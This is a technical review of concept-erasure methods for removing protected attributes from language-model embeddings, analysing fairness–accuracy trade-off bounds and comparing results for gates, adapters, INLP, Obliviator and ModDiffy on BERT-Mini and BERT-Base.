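The autoencoder's 56% on BIOS and ConGater's 58.7% measure different things, mainly because the texts differ. Studies of gates and adapters first delete names, pronouns and other explicit markers, so their methods only have to hide subtler clues, and probe accuracy starts at about 67%. INLP and its successors leave in markers such as "she", and probe accuracy starts at 99.4%. Fine-tuning doesn't explain this difference, since Akbari and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT also started at 99.4%.

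The scores are also measured differently. ConGater's 58.7% is a balanced accuracy averaged over five probes, with chance at 50%. The autoencoder's 56% is an ordinary accuracy from the strongest of several probes, with chance at 53.7%. Task accuracy also starts at different levels, about 80% for a classifier on frozen embeddings and 84% to 85% for encoders or adapters trained on the task. A gate that keeps task accuracy at 85% has therefore not necessarily preserved more than an autoencoder that keeps it at 74%.

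Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues tested removal without an adversary on age, but the evaluations of INLP, LEACE, Obliviator, LEOPARD and the autoencoder covered gender, race or other concepts but not age. HSIC does not exclude age, because *L* can hold similarities between any number of age groups. A direct comparison would apply the autoencoder and Obliviator to embeddings from an encoder fine-tuned on cleaned biographies and on PAN16, then test the results with the same probes used for the gates and subnetworks.

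## Why removal costs accuracy when attribute and task are correlated

Suppose a sentiment dataset contains 100 tweets from each of two groups, and one group's tweets are positive much more often.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 |

Suppose 80 of group A's 100 tweets are positive, but only 20 of group B's 100 are. A classifier whose predictions are independent of the group must label the same share of tweets positive in both. If it labels 50 positive in each group, it mislabels at least 30 of A's positive tweets and at least 30 of B's negative ones. That makes at least 60 errors in 200 tweets, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%, however good the encoder is.

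Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule. Call the share of positive texts in a group its *base rate*, *p*_A or *p*_B, and let *q*_A and *q*_B be the shares that the classifier calls positive. The error rate in group A is at least |*p*_A − *q*_A|, because every surplus or missing positive answer is a mistake. The same holds for B, so

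error_A + error_B ≥ |*p*_A − *q*_A| + |*p*_B − *q*_B| ≥ |*p*_A − *p*_B| − |*q*_A − *q*_B|.

If the predictions are independent of the group, *q*_A equals *q*_B and the last term is zero. The two error rates then add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 0.6 here. If the groups are the same size, the average error is at least 30%.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size, so overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on the smaller group is low. If group A wrote 90% of the tweets, a classifier that calls 80% of each group's tweets positive could get all of A's tweets right and 60% of B's wrong, and still have an overall accuracy of 94%.

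### What incomplete removal allows

The same inequality also gives the limit when the embeddings still depend partly on the group. In the example, accuracy can reach at most 70% plus half the gap between *q*_A and *q*_B. That gap can't exceed the total variation distance *D* between the two groups' embeddings, and the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½·*D*. Each point of leakage, measured as probe accuracy above 50%, therefore raises the limit on task accuracy by one point. Perfect task accuracy requires at least 30 points of leakage, or a probe score of 80%, which is the score of a probe given only the correct sentiment. This holds for probes tested on tweets with the same 80–20 split.

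Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on US census records, with a network that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained the network against an adversary for gender at four removal weights. The last column applies the inequality to their results. All figures except λ are percentages or percentage points.

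| λ | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's errors | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

The errors were well above the bound throughout, because census records don't determine income. Removing most of the dependence added little error. At λ = 5, the gap had shrunk by more than four-fifths and the overall error had risen by 0.9 points. Raising λ to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The bound barely moved between those two settings, so it can't explain the extra error. The heavier weight on the adversary probably made the network worse at its task.

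### Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets

The 80–20 table has the same proportions as Elazar and Goldberg's skewed sentiment data, which groups tweets by dialect. Their encoder trained against one adversary kept 76.8% task accuracy, above the 70% limit for complete independence. The comparison is valid only if they measured task accuracy on tweets with the same skew. They say they trained and tested the probes on balanced tweets, but not which tweets they used to measure task accuracy.

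Without an adversary, sentiment accuracy was 67.4% on the balanced data and 79.5% on the skewed data. This gap suggests that the test tweets were skewed, because using dialect as a clue can raise accuracy only if dialect predicts sentiment in those tweets. An LSTM trained to predict race was right for 83.9% of tweets, so guessing sentiment from its predictions would be about 70% accurate on skewed tweets and 50% on balanced ones. For gender in the mention task, accuracy instead fell slightly under skew, from 77.5% to 76.8%. But gender is harder to predict from a tweet than race, so it helps the encoder less.

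If the test tweets were skewed, the encoder's predictions must have depended on race, because the inequality implies that its rates of positive predictions for the two groups differed by at least 13.6 points. The probe also scored 60.6% on balanced tweets, where sentiment does not help predict race, so the embedding held information about race beyond what sentiment reveals.

The ensemble of five adversaries reached 71.5%, still slightly above the limit. Lower task accuracy didn't always mean better removal. With a single adversary of 1,000 units, task accuracy fell to 70.5%, about as low as complete independence would require, yet the probe still predicted race 18.4 points above chance. On balanced data, where the bound on the loss is 0, adversarial training still reduced sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points, so some of the loss must have causes other than the correlation.

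### Hiding the attribute only within each task class

The bound follows from requiring the embedding to be independent of the group over the whole dataset. *Separation* instead requires independence only among texts with the same task label. A perfect classifier satisfies it, because all positive tweets get the same answer whoever wrote them. For yes-or-no decisions, separation means equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates (the share of negative texts called positive) across groups.

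*Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats global removal as the wrong goal when the task is allowed to reveal something about the attribute. It proves that removing the attribute from the whole dataset rules out task scores that are informative about the task but reveal nothing about the attribute within a task class.

Demanding both properties is worse still. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, features that satisfy independence and separation carry no information about the task. The reason is easy to see in the example. The share of a group's tweets called positive is

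*q* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If both rates are the same for the two groups, their shares differ by 0.6 · (TPR − FPR). Making that difference 0 requires TPR = FPR, so the classifier calls positive and negative tweets positive equally often and scores 50%. The classifier that reached 70% did better only by treating the groups differently. It recognised 62.5% of A's positive tweets and all of B's.

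Smola and Smola also give a limit for approximate removal. For a yes-or-no decision it is

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |*p*_A − *p*_B|,

where ε is the gap in positive predictions and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. If ε and ρ add up to 6 points in the 80–20 example, TPR and FPR can be at most 10 points apart.

They tested this on two sets of income records and one of criminal defendants. Encoders trained with adversaries, MMD or a third method mostly fell well short of the limit, so they lost more predictive signal than the theory requires. A rule that set randomised thresholds for each group came much closer, and reached the limit over part of the range. But the rule requires each person's group as an input for every decision, so it can't replace an embedding that hides the group.

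### How much information perfect removal can keep

Independence also limits what an embedding can retain for purposes other than one task. Let *X* be the original embedding, *A* the attribute and *Z* the cleaned embedding. If *Z* reveals nothing about *A*, then

*I*(*Z*;*X*) ≤ *H*(*X*|*A*),

which is the same ceiling as in the theorem behind the conditional autoencoder. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, investigated when a cleaned embedding can reach it. They assume that there are finitely many possible embeddings and that no embedding occurs in more than one group.

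One example has four equally common embeddings, *x*₁ and *x*₂ in one group and *x*₃ and *x*₄ in the other. Mapping *x*₁ and *x*₃ to *z*₁, and *x*₂ and *x*₄ to *z*₂, hides the group completely. It keeps one of the original two bits of information, which is the most a mapping can keep while hiding the group completely. This works because the embeddings in one group have the same set of probabilities as those in the other.

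Now suppose the second group's embeddings have probabilities of 90% and 10%, which makes the ceiling 0.73 bits. To give both groups the same distribution over *z*₁ and *z*₂, a map has to send at least one embedding sometimes to *z*₁ and sometimes to *z*₂. A map that makes *z*₁ and *z*₂ equally common keeps at most 0.55 bits. Finding the best map is computationally hard, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an approximate algorithm. On artificial data, their method reached the ceiling when the groups' distributions matched and fell below it when they didn't.

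Keeping the most information doesn't guarantee good task accuracy. In the four-embedding example, suppose *x*₁ and *x*₄ are positive and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are negative. Pairing *x*₁ with *x*₃ mixes a positive text from one group with a negative text from the other, so no task head can beat chance. Pairing *x*₁ with *x*₄ keeps the same one bit and allows perfect accuracy. Without task labels, a removal method cannot directly determine which pairing is better.

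Real embeddings may offer more guidance, since texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues removed religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, toxicity predictions depended less on religion and were only slightly less accurate. However, their guarantee of perfect removal requires the true distributions, which they had to estimate from a sample.

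### When the probe uses task features

The limits so far apply to any method. Methods that use a classifier to find the attribute, such as INLP and adversarial training, can reduce task accuracy further. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this classifier may use task features even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict the attribute. Removing the features the classifier uses can then remove task information too.

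A linear probe for the attribute can use task information even in a setting chosen to make its job easy. In this setting, the encoder is fixed, some coordinates of the embedding depend only on the attribute and the rest serve the task, and the attribute's coordinates alone separate the groups perfectly. The probe is trained to maximise its *margin*, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest texts. Under mild conditions, training with cross-entropy eventually approaches the same solution. If the task coordinates also separate the groups among the texts nearest the boundary, giving those coordinates some weight widens the margin, even if the correlation doesn't hold for the rest of the data.

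Kumar, Tan and Sharma illustrate the consequences with one coordinate for gender and one for profession. The following numbers are invented but show the same effect. The original task head uses only the profession coordinate. It classifies positive values as nurse and negative values as surgeon, which is correct for all six people.

| Person | Gender, profession | After one INLP step | Task head's answer |
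|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Undecided |
| Female nurse | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | Surgeon |
| Female surgeon | 3, −1 | 2, −2 | Surgeon |
| Male nurse | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | Nurse |
| Male surgeon | −3, −1 | −1, 1 | Nurse |
| Male surgeon | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | Undecided |

A probe that used only the gender coordinate would have a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally gives the widest possible margin, 1.41, so training produces a probe with equal weights. INLP then deletes that probe's direction, (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates. Before the deletion, the task head ignored gender. Where it still predicts an occupation, its prediction now depends entirely on gender, and it labels every woman a surgeon and every man a nurse.

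Later projections cannot reverse this damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also prove that each further projection that deletes something new shrinks the embedding, so enough projections can destroy all its information.

Their theorem on adversarial training has a similar set-up. The encoder stays fixed, and a trainable linear layer feeds a linear task head and a linear adversary. The theorem assumes that the attribute's features and the task's features perfectly separate their respective classes. It also assumes that the attribute's features predict the task label for the texts closest to the task head's decision boundary.

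Under these assumptions, there is a version of the trainable layer that passes on attribute information and gives the task head a wider margin than a layer that passes on none. The adversary's accuracy is the same with both layers, so we can't use it to tell which one training has found. The full adversarial objective can even favour the layer that leaks the attribute, but only when the attribute and task labels match for the texts nearest the task boundary, and the attribute's features predict the task label for those texts better than they predict the attribute for the adversary's hardest texts.

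In the two-dimensional version, the layer outputs a single number, which can be the profession coordinate alone or that coordinate plus a little of the gender coordinate. Both give 100% accuracy for profession and 50% for gender, but the mixture moves the hardest cases further from the task boundary. Training therefore produces the mixture, and the final classifier uses gender.

### Tests on tweets, sentence pairs and synthetic text

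Kumar, Tan and Sharma then tested both methods without these assumptions. They used RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each task, for the three real datasets, and sums of GloVe word vectors for the synthetic one.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentioned another user | Gender |
| Twitter-AAE (from the DIAL tweets) | Sentiment | Race, by dialect |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Presence of words such as "never" |
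| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

The experiments varied κ, the share of texts in which the task label and the attribute match. At κ = 0.5 the two are uncorrelated, and in the 80–20 example κ = 0.8.

The INLP experiments started from clean classifiers, trained on texts with only one value of the attribute so that the attribute could not help predict the task label. Removal should have left these classifiers unchanged. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and faster at higher κ. On MultiNLI it fell to chance at every κ above 0.5, and on both sets of tweets it fell below 60%. The task head stayed frozen in these runs, so the figures measure damage to an existing classifier, not how much task information remained in the embeddings.

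Stopping removal when task accuracy begins to drop avoids the collapse but can leave the classifier more biased than before. When removal was stopped at that point on the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before removal.

INLP did much less harm on the biographies, lowering occupation accuracy by less than six points. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on a single occupation, so occupation could not help it predict gender. The choice of training texts for the probe may therefore matter as much as the projection.

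For adversarial training, Kumar, Tan and Sharma followed Elazar and Goldberg's procedure and chose the adversary strength that removed the most attribute information. On MultiNLI, probe accuracy stopped falling at a level that tracked κ. Even successful removal should produce this result, because the task features alone predict the attribute with accuracy κ. The base-rate bound gives the same figure, since perfect task accuracy at κ = 0.8 requires a probe score of at least 80%. However, a probe score equal to κ doesn't prove that removal succeeded, because attribute features could also have contributed to it.

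### The spuriousness score

Since the probe score is ambiguous, Kumar, Tan and Sharma measure whether the task classifier uses the attribute. They look at the texts that go against the correlation, which in the 80–20 table are A's 20 negative tweets and B's 20 positive ones. A classifier that relies on the group will do badly on these. The *spuriousness score* of a classifier *f* is

ψ(*f*) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|,

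where Acc_f is its accuracy on those texts and Acc* is that of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier gets 32 of the 40 tweets right and *f* gets 24, the score is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25. A score of 0 means that *f* does as well as the clean classifier.

Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above 0. It made no significant difference on PAN16 and Twitter-AAE. On the synthetic text, the classifier's score was 0 after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training, so trying to remove the attribute had introduced a dependence on it. The same happened on MultiNLI when the method started with a clean classifier. The classifier's score was low at every κ before adversarial training and rose once it began.

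The score depends on a good estimate of Acc*. To estimate it, Kumar, Tan and Sharma train the clean classifier on a subsample in which everyone has the same attribute value, so it is trained on fewer texts and only one group. If *f* outperforms the clean classifier only because of this difference in training data, *f* will still appear spurious, because the score uses an absolute value. On the synthetic text, where they could change the attribute directly and measure how the prediction changed, the score agreed well with this direct measure (a correlation of 0.83).

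### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Akbari and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". They applied Obliviator, their HSIC-based method, to larger language models' embeddings of the biographies. When Obliviator used task labels on embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, occupation accuracy fell only mildly as the gender probe's accuracy approached chance.

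On the biographies, the base-rate bound alone doesn't force classifiers on frozen BERT embeddings to lose accuracy. With many classes, the bound uses half the summed absolute difference between men's and women's occupation rates instead of the difference in base rates. That figure is about 0.29 for the occupations predicted from BERT's embeddings before removal. If the true occupations differ by about as much, predictions completely independent of gender could still reach an accuracy of roughly 87%. The classifiers reach only 80% without any removal.

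The DeepSeek result does not quite demonstrate complete removal. The published parity difference of 1.2 points, averaged over 28 occupations, means that someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with about 58% balanced accuracy. Some of the preserved task accuracy may depend on this remaining link between gender and predicted occupation.

The amount of accuracy lost also depends on the removal method. On the same BERT embeddings and at about the same probe score, the conditional autoencoder kept occupation accuracy about 13 points higher than Obliviator did with task labels. At least that much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable, so its curve for BERT can't reflect only what BERT has learned. Simai and colleagues found that their autoencoder also had the better trade-off on embeddings from GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek. Saillenfest and Lemberger found another avoidable loss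 in LEOPARD, where lowering the rank below a certain point removed little more of the attribute but considerably reduced task performance.

Akbari and colleagues' experiment with tweets shows that accuracy after removal depends on how skewed the data are. They used DeepMoji embeddings without task labels and varied the share of each sentiment class that came from its more common dialect group. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of removal.

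| Race probe | 50% (balanced) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Removal lowered accuracy by less than a point on balanced data and by nearly 15 points at the strongest skew. Accuracy before removal was also lower at the strongest skew, the opposite of what Elazar and Goldberg saw, which suggests that the test tweets here were balanced. If so, the base-rate bound on the test tweets was 0 and did not require the loss. The loss would then have come from removing race using tweets in which sentiment and race were correlated, so making the embedding independent of race also deleted sentiment. Smola and Smola's theorem covers the extreme case, in which nothing in the embedding distinguishes the groups, either overall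 or within a sentiment class. Nothing then predicts sentiment either, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Balanced training data can prevent this loss if the correlation comes only from how the texts were collected, but a better encoder can't. If the base rates really differ between groups, balancing the data changes the goal from hiding the group entirely to hiding it within each task class. The embedding can then keep the information the task needs, but predictions made from it will still differ between groups in use. If those predictions must be independent of the group, no encoder or removal method can avoid the loss set by the base-rate bound.

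## Loss of task accuracy in small networks

The base-rate bound depends only on the data, so it is the same for every encoder trained on the same texts, but removal can still reduce one encoder's accuracy more than another's. Masoudian and colleagues repeated their gate experiments on BERT-Mini, which has a third of BERT-Base's layers and vector length and a tenth of its parameters. Each table cell gives task accuracy, then the average probe score. A probe guessing at random would score 20% for age and 50% for the other attributes.

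| Training (BERT-Mini) | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.4 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 92.4 | 91.5 / 65.4 | 91.5 / 40.9 |
| Adapters | 82.1 / 65.2 | 81.3 / 93.5 | 81.5 / 65.5 | 81.6 / 37.4 |
| Full, adversary | 81.7 / 60.4 | 79.3 / 81.4 | 90.3 / 58.6 | 90.3 / 27.9 |
| Adapters, adversary | 82.1 / 61.4 | 80.7 / 75.9 | 81.3 / 53.1 | 81.1 / 21.7 |
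| ConGater | 81.7 / 59.2 | 81.9 / 62.5 | 90.2 / 56.4 | 89.9 / 21.8 |

With the gates fully on, ConGater's accuracy with BERT-Mini fell on PAN16 from 91.5% to 90.2% when it removed gender and to 89.9% when it removed age. On BIOS it fell from 82.4% to 81.7%. With BERT-Base, the same method lost no accuracy on either dataset. The gates also removed less of the gender leakage from BERT-Mini, leaving 59% of it on BIOS and 42% on PAN16, compared with 50% and 27% for BERT-Base.

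On FDCL18, accuracy rose from a baseline of 79.9% to 81.9% with ConGater, but probably not because the gates removed dialect. Adapters reached 81.3% without removing anything. Kumar and colleagues report 81.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-Mini on this dataset, and Hauzenberger and colleagues report 82.1%, so the 79.9% baseline looks unusually low.

### Learning cost and removal cost

Adapters with an adversary scored about ten points below full fine-tuning on PAN16. They may have learned the task badly, or removal may have done the damage. Subtraction separates the two costs:

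learning cost = full fine-tuning − adapters without removal
removal cost = adapters without removal − adapters with removal.

Nearly all of the loss in task accuracy occurs before an adversary is added. For gender, the loss is 10.0 points (91.5 − 81.5) before the adversary is added and another 0.2 points (81.5 − 81.3) afterward. For age, the corresponding losses are 9.9 and 0.5 points.

Masoudian and colleagues assume that the adapters lacked the capacity to learn this task, but Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the training settings were the problem. They tried four learning rates and five bottleneck widths, and their adapters on BERT-Mini reached 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for full fine-tuning. Masoudian and colleagues list a single task learning rate, 0.00002, and a narrow bottleneck. The bottleneck is probably not the main problem, because Hauzenberger and colleagues got only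 78.4% with one half as wide as the encoder's vectors.

A result on BERT-Base is also evidence against a lack of capacity as the cause. Hauzenberger and colleagues' adapters scored 87.3% when trained on the task alone and 92.2% when trained with adversaries for gender and age as well. Adversaries don't add capacity to an adapter, so the adapters trained on the task alone could presumably have done better with different training.

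The low starting accuracy also makes 0.2 points a doubtful estimate of how much removal lowers accuracy, since an adapter that has learned less of the task has less to lose. With Kumar and colleagues' tuned adapters on BERT-Mini, removing gender lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and removing age lowered it by 0.1. On BERT-Base, removing gender raised accuracy by 1.0 point and removing age lowered it by 3.5. It is hard to see a simple effect of model size in these four results.

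ConGater loses little or no accuracy from training a small network, because its gates sit on a fully fine-tuned encoder. Its losses of 1.3 and 1.6 points on PAN16 are therefore fairly direct estimates of the accuracy lost to removal itself.

### The entanglement hypothesis

Masoudian and colleagues suggest that in BERT-Mini the information about the attribute and the task "might be intertwined", so that a gate cannot filter out one without losing some of the other. They did not test this hypothesis.

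A rough calculation shows when a narrow embedding would cause a loss of task accuracy. Suppose the task head relies on one direction in a *d*-dimensional embedding, and removal deletes *k* directions that carry the attribute. If the directions are oriented at random, removal takes away on average *k*/*d* of the task direction's squared length. For *k* = 1, this is 0.4% in BERT-Mini's 256 dimensions and 0.1% in BERT-Base's 768, both negligible. For *k* = 50, it is 20% and 7%.

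Width alone therefore matters only if the attribute takes up many dimensions. It may well, since Saillenfest and Lemberger found that strong erasure often requires neutralising a large subspace. But they worked with embeddings of fixed width, and an attribute might take up fewer dimensions in a smaller encoder. Training also doesn't orient directions at random, and it could push the task and attribute directions apart, or together if the task and attribute are correlated in the data.

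### BERT-Mini in the DAM and ModDiffy studies

If entanglement in BERT-Mini makes a loss of task accuracy unavoidable on a dataset, other removal methods should also lose accuracy on that dataset. Kumar et al. and Hauzenberger et al. both ran their full set of experiments on BERT-Mini. The table cells again give task accuracy and probe score, but here the probe is the best of five. The PAN16 columns give results for models that remove only the attribute shown.

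| Study | Training (BERT-Mini) | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 82.9 / 65.5 | 82.1 / 90.3 | 91.5 / 64.8 | 91.5 / 46.8 |
| | Full, adversary | 81.6 / 56.4 | 80.0 / 73.7 | 91.7 / 54.6 | 91.1 / 39.1 |
| | Adapters | 81.6 / 65.7 | 81.9 / 79.2 | 78.4 / 65.8 | 78.4 / 35.3 |
| | Adapters, adversary | 81.5 / 63.4 | 81.1 / 64.6 | 78.1 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 27.3 |
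| | ModDiffy, post-hoc | 83.1 / 57.3 | 81.6 / 69.7 | 91.7 / 55.7 | 91.4 / 34.8 |
| | ModDiffy, parallel | 81.5 / 55.7 | 80.2 / 73.8 | 91.6 / 55.9 | 91.3 / 37.6 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 82.8 / 65.1 | 81.8 / 92.7 | 90.4 / 64.4 | 90.4 / 30.8 |
| | Full, adversary | 81.5 / 57.3 | 79.2 / 76.1 | 91.9 / 54.6 | 91.1 / 22.3 |
| | Adapters | 81.8 / 66.6 | 81.2 / 93.7 | 90.0 / 68.7 | 90.0 / 36.0 |
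| | Adapters, adversary | 81.7 / 63.0 | 81.5 / 82.0 | 88.5 / 56.9 | 89.9 / 24.8 |
| | DAM | 82.0 / 57.8 | 81.1 / 77.5 | 90.5 / 54.4 | 90.3 / 22.0 |

The next table shows each method's accuracy minus that of ordinary fine-tuning in the same study, in percentage points, for BERT-Mini and then BERT-Base. The differences come from the unrounded scores.

| Method | Study | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender |
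|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, adversary | Masoudian and colleagues | −0.7 / −0.6 | −0.6 / 0.0 | −1.2 / −1.2 |
| Full, adversary | Hauzenberger and colleagues | −1.3 / +0.1 | −2.1 / −0.1 | +0.2 / +0.2 |
| Full, adversary | Kumar and colleagues | −1.3 / −0.9 | −2.7 / −0.7 | +1.5 / +0.6 |
| ConGater | Masoudian and colleagues | −0.7 / +0.4 | +2.0 / 0.0 | −1.3 / +0.2 |
| ModDiffy, parallel | Hauzenberger and colleagues | −1.4 / +0.1 | −1.9 / −0.8 | +0.1 / 0.0 |
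| ModDiffy, post-hoc | Hauzenberger and colleagues | +0.2 / +0.4 | −0.5 / −0.7 | +0.2 / +0.2 |
| DAM | Kumar and colleagues | −0.8 / −0.2 | −0.8 / −0.1 | +0.1 / +0.2 |

BERT-Mini usually lost more accuracy than BERT-Base on BIOS and FDCL18, which is consistent with removal being harder in a small network. But the dataset with the largest loss varies by method. ConGater lost most on PAN16 and gained on FDCL18. In the two earlier studies, adversarial fine-tuning and parallel ModDiffy lost most on FDCL18 and nothing on PAN16 when they removed gender. In Masoudian and colleagues' own experiments, adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy on PAN16 by 1.2 points at both network sizes. Entanglement in the encoder can't fully explain the losses if they depend so much on the method.

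DAM's small losses in accuracy come mostly from how its task adapter learns the task, rather than from removing protected attributes. The task adapter alone scored 81.8% on BIOS, and adding the removal adapters and fusion layer gave 82.0%.

Post-hoc ModDiffy is the clearest counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. It cut BERT-Mini's gender leakage from 15.5 to 7.3 points on BIOS and from 14.8 to 5.7 points on PAN16, with no loss of accuracy on either. On PAN16, the best of its five probes scored 55.7%, slightly below the average of 56.4% for ConGater, which lost 1.3 points of accuracy. So a network of this size can hide gender about that well without losing accuracy. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because ModDiffy changes the encoder's parameters and can recompute the embedding, whereas a gate can only shrink coordinates that the encoder has already mixed.

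A small network may also retain more of its leakage after adversarial removal. On PAN16, parallel ModDiffy left 40% of the gender leakage and 66% of the age leakage in BERT-Mini, compared with 15% and 30% in BERT-Base. Accuracy hardly changed in either model. A larger removal weight might have removed more leakage from BERT-Mini but lowered its accuracy, so these results don't show that removing the same share of leakage would affect accuracy equally in both models.

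In Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiments on BIOS, INLP left BERT-Mini with higher task accuracy than BERT-Base (71.1% against 66.2%). However, the gender probe was also more accurate on BERT-Mini, scoring 59.8% against 50.5% on BERT-Base.

### Other explanations for ConGater's losses

Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the losses on PAN16. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the fine-tuned BERT-Mini and at most 0.2 for ConGater. The drop of 0.7 points on BIOS is less certain, because ConGater's standard deviation there was 0.4. The BERT-Base baseline on PAN16 had a standard deviation of 1.8, so its mean could easily be off by a point. But Hauzenberger and colleagues got almost the same baseline, 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over five runs.

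The training settings are a more serious alternative explanation for the loss. Masoudian and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all three encoders, including the learning rates, the number of epochs and a removal weight of 1. Settings that suit BERT-Base may not suit a network with a tenth of its parameters. Masoudian and colleagues also give the layer width as 768 in the table. If that width applies to the five adversaries trained on BERT-Mini, their layers were three times as wide as the embeddings they received.

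The gates shrink with the encoder. The listed bottleneck factor for PAN16 is 12, which presumably gives each gate network 64 hidden units on BERT-Base but only 21 on BERT-Mini. For BIOS the factor is 2, which would give 384 and 128 units. BERT-Mini thus had its narrowest gates on PAN16, where it lost the most accuracy. A gate with 21 hidden units may be too small to separate task information from gender, even if the encoder separates them well. This explanation is incomplete, because BERT-Mini lost no accuracy on FDCL18, where its gates would have had only 32 units.

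The training schedule could matter too. Masoudian and colleagues trained their classification gates in parallel with the encoder. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiments, post-hoc ModDiffy was 1.6 points more accurate than parallel ModDiffy with BERT-Mini on BIOS and 1.4 points more accurate on FDCL18. With BERT-Base the difference was 0.3 points or less. A small encoder may do better if it finishes learning the task first. Training BERT-Mini's gates post hoc would be an easy way to test this.

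Finally, BERT-Mini differs from BERT-Base in depth as well as width. It has four layers, so only three follow the first gate and can repair the damage it does, compared with eleven in BERT-Base. It also learned less from pretraining, as smaller networks generally do, so its knowledge of occupations or tweets may rest on fewer clues. If some of those clues also reveal gender, the encoder has fewer alternatives when removal suppresses them. This would be a kind of entanglement, but better pretraining might fix it without enlarging the network.

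### Larger and compressed models

Akbari and colleagues similarly expected larger, more capable models to keep occupation and gender further apart. They tested this by running Obliviator on four models' frozen embeddings of the biographies.

| Model | Embedding width | How a text becomes one vector | Trade-off curve compared with BERT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | Vector of a special starting token | – |
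| GPT-2 | 768 | Average over tokens | About the same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | Average over tokens | Better |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4,096 | Average over tokens | Better, with only a mild loss if task labels are used |

Models of similar size had similar curves, and larger models had better ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But Llama and DeepSeek also have more layers, were trained on far more text, and were tuned to follow instructions, any of which could explain their better curves. Averaging over tokens is a less likely cause, since GPT-2's embeddings were also averaged and did no better than BERT's.

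The removal procedure also changed. In each round, Obliviator keeps the functions whose eigenvalues, as a fraction of the largest, exceed a threshold. Akbari and colleagues set this threshold to 0.0001 for biographies but lowered it to 0.00001 for Llama and DeepSeek, the two models whose curves improved. A lower threshold keeps more functions and may preserve more information about occupation.

Other methods did not benefit from larger language models in the same way as Obliviator. INLP and FaRM performed about as well on Llama's embeddings as on BERT's, and KRaM improved somewhat. After FaRM or KRaM was applied, GPT-2's embeddings were nearly useless for predicting occupation, although they are as wide as BERT's. Obliviator did not improve steadily with model size either. Without task labels, its improvement over BERT was similar on DeepSeek and Llama, although DeepSeek has several times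 as many parameters as Llama. The autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* had a better trade-off than Obliviator on the same BERT embeddings, so the choice of method matters as well.

Personal information may be spread over many directions in a wide embedding. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the self-descriptions in the answerers' profiles. They looked for directions in which Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings of the answers vary together with embeddings of the self-descriptions. The strength of these directions declined gradually, without a sharp drop after the first few, so they concluded that information about users is spread over many directions. However, a self-description covers many traits at once, so the result doesn't show how many directions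 gender or age would need.

Recent work on compressed models mostly measures how compression affects bias. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews an earlier study of speech encoders in which probes of the embeddings found more gender bias but less age bias after distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Pruning whole rows of parameters reduced bias. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) presents a method meant to limit the bias that pruning adds to a language model, and measures that bias by how often the model answers "Not stated" when a question gives no basis for choosing a group. These measurements suggest that the effect of compression depends on the attribute, but they don't show whether removing an attribute lowers task accuracy more in a compressed encoder than in a larger one. Masoudian and colleagues put gates on a distilled encoder in their search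 experiment, but not on the larger model it came from.

### An experiment to separate width, depth and pretraining

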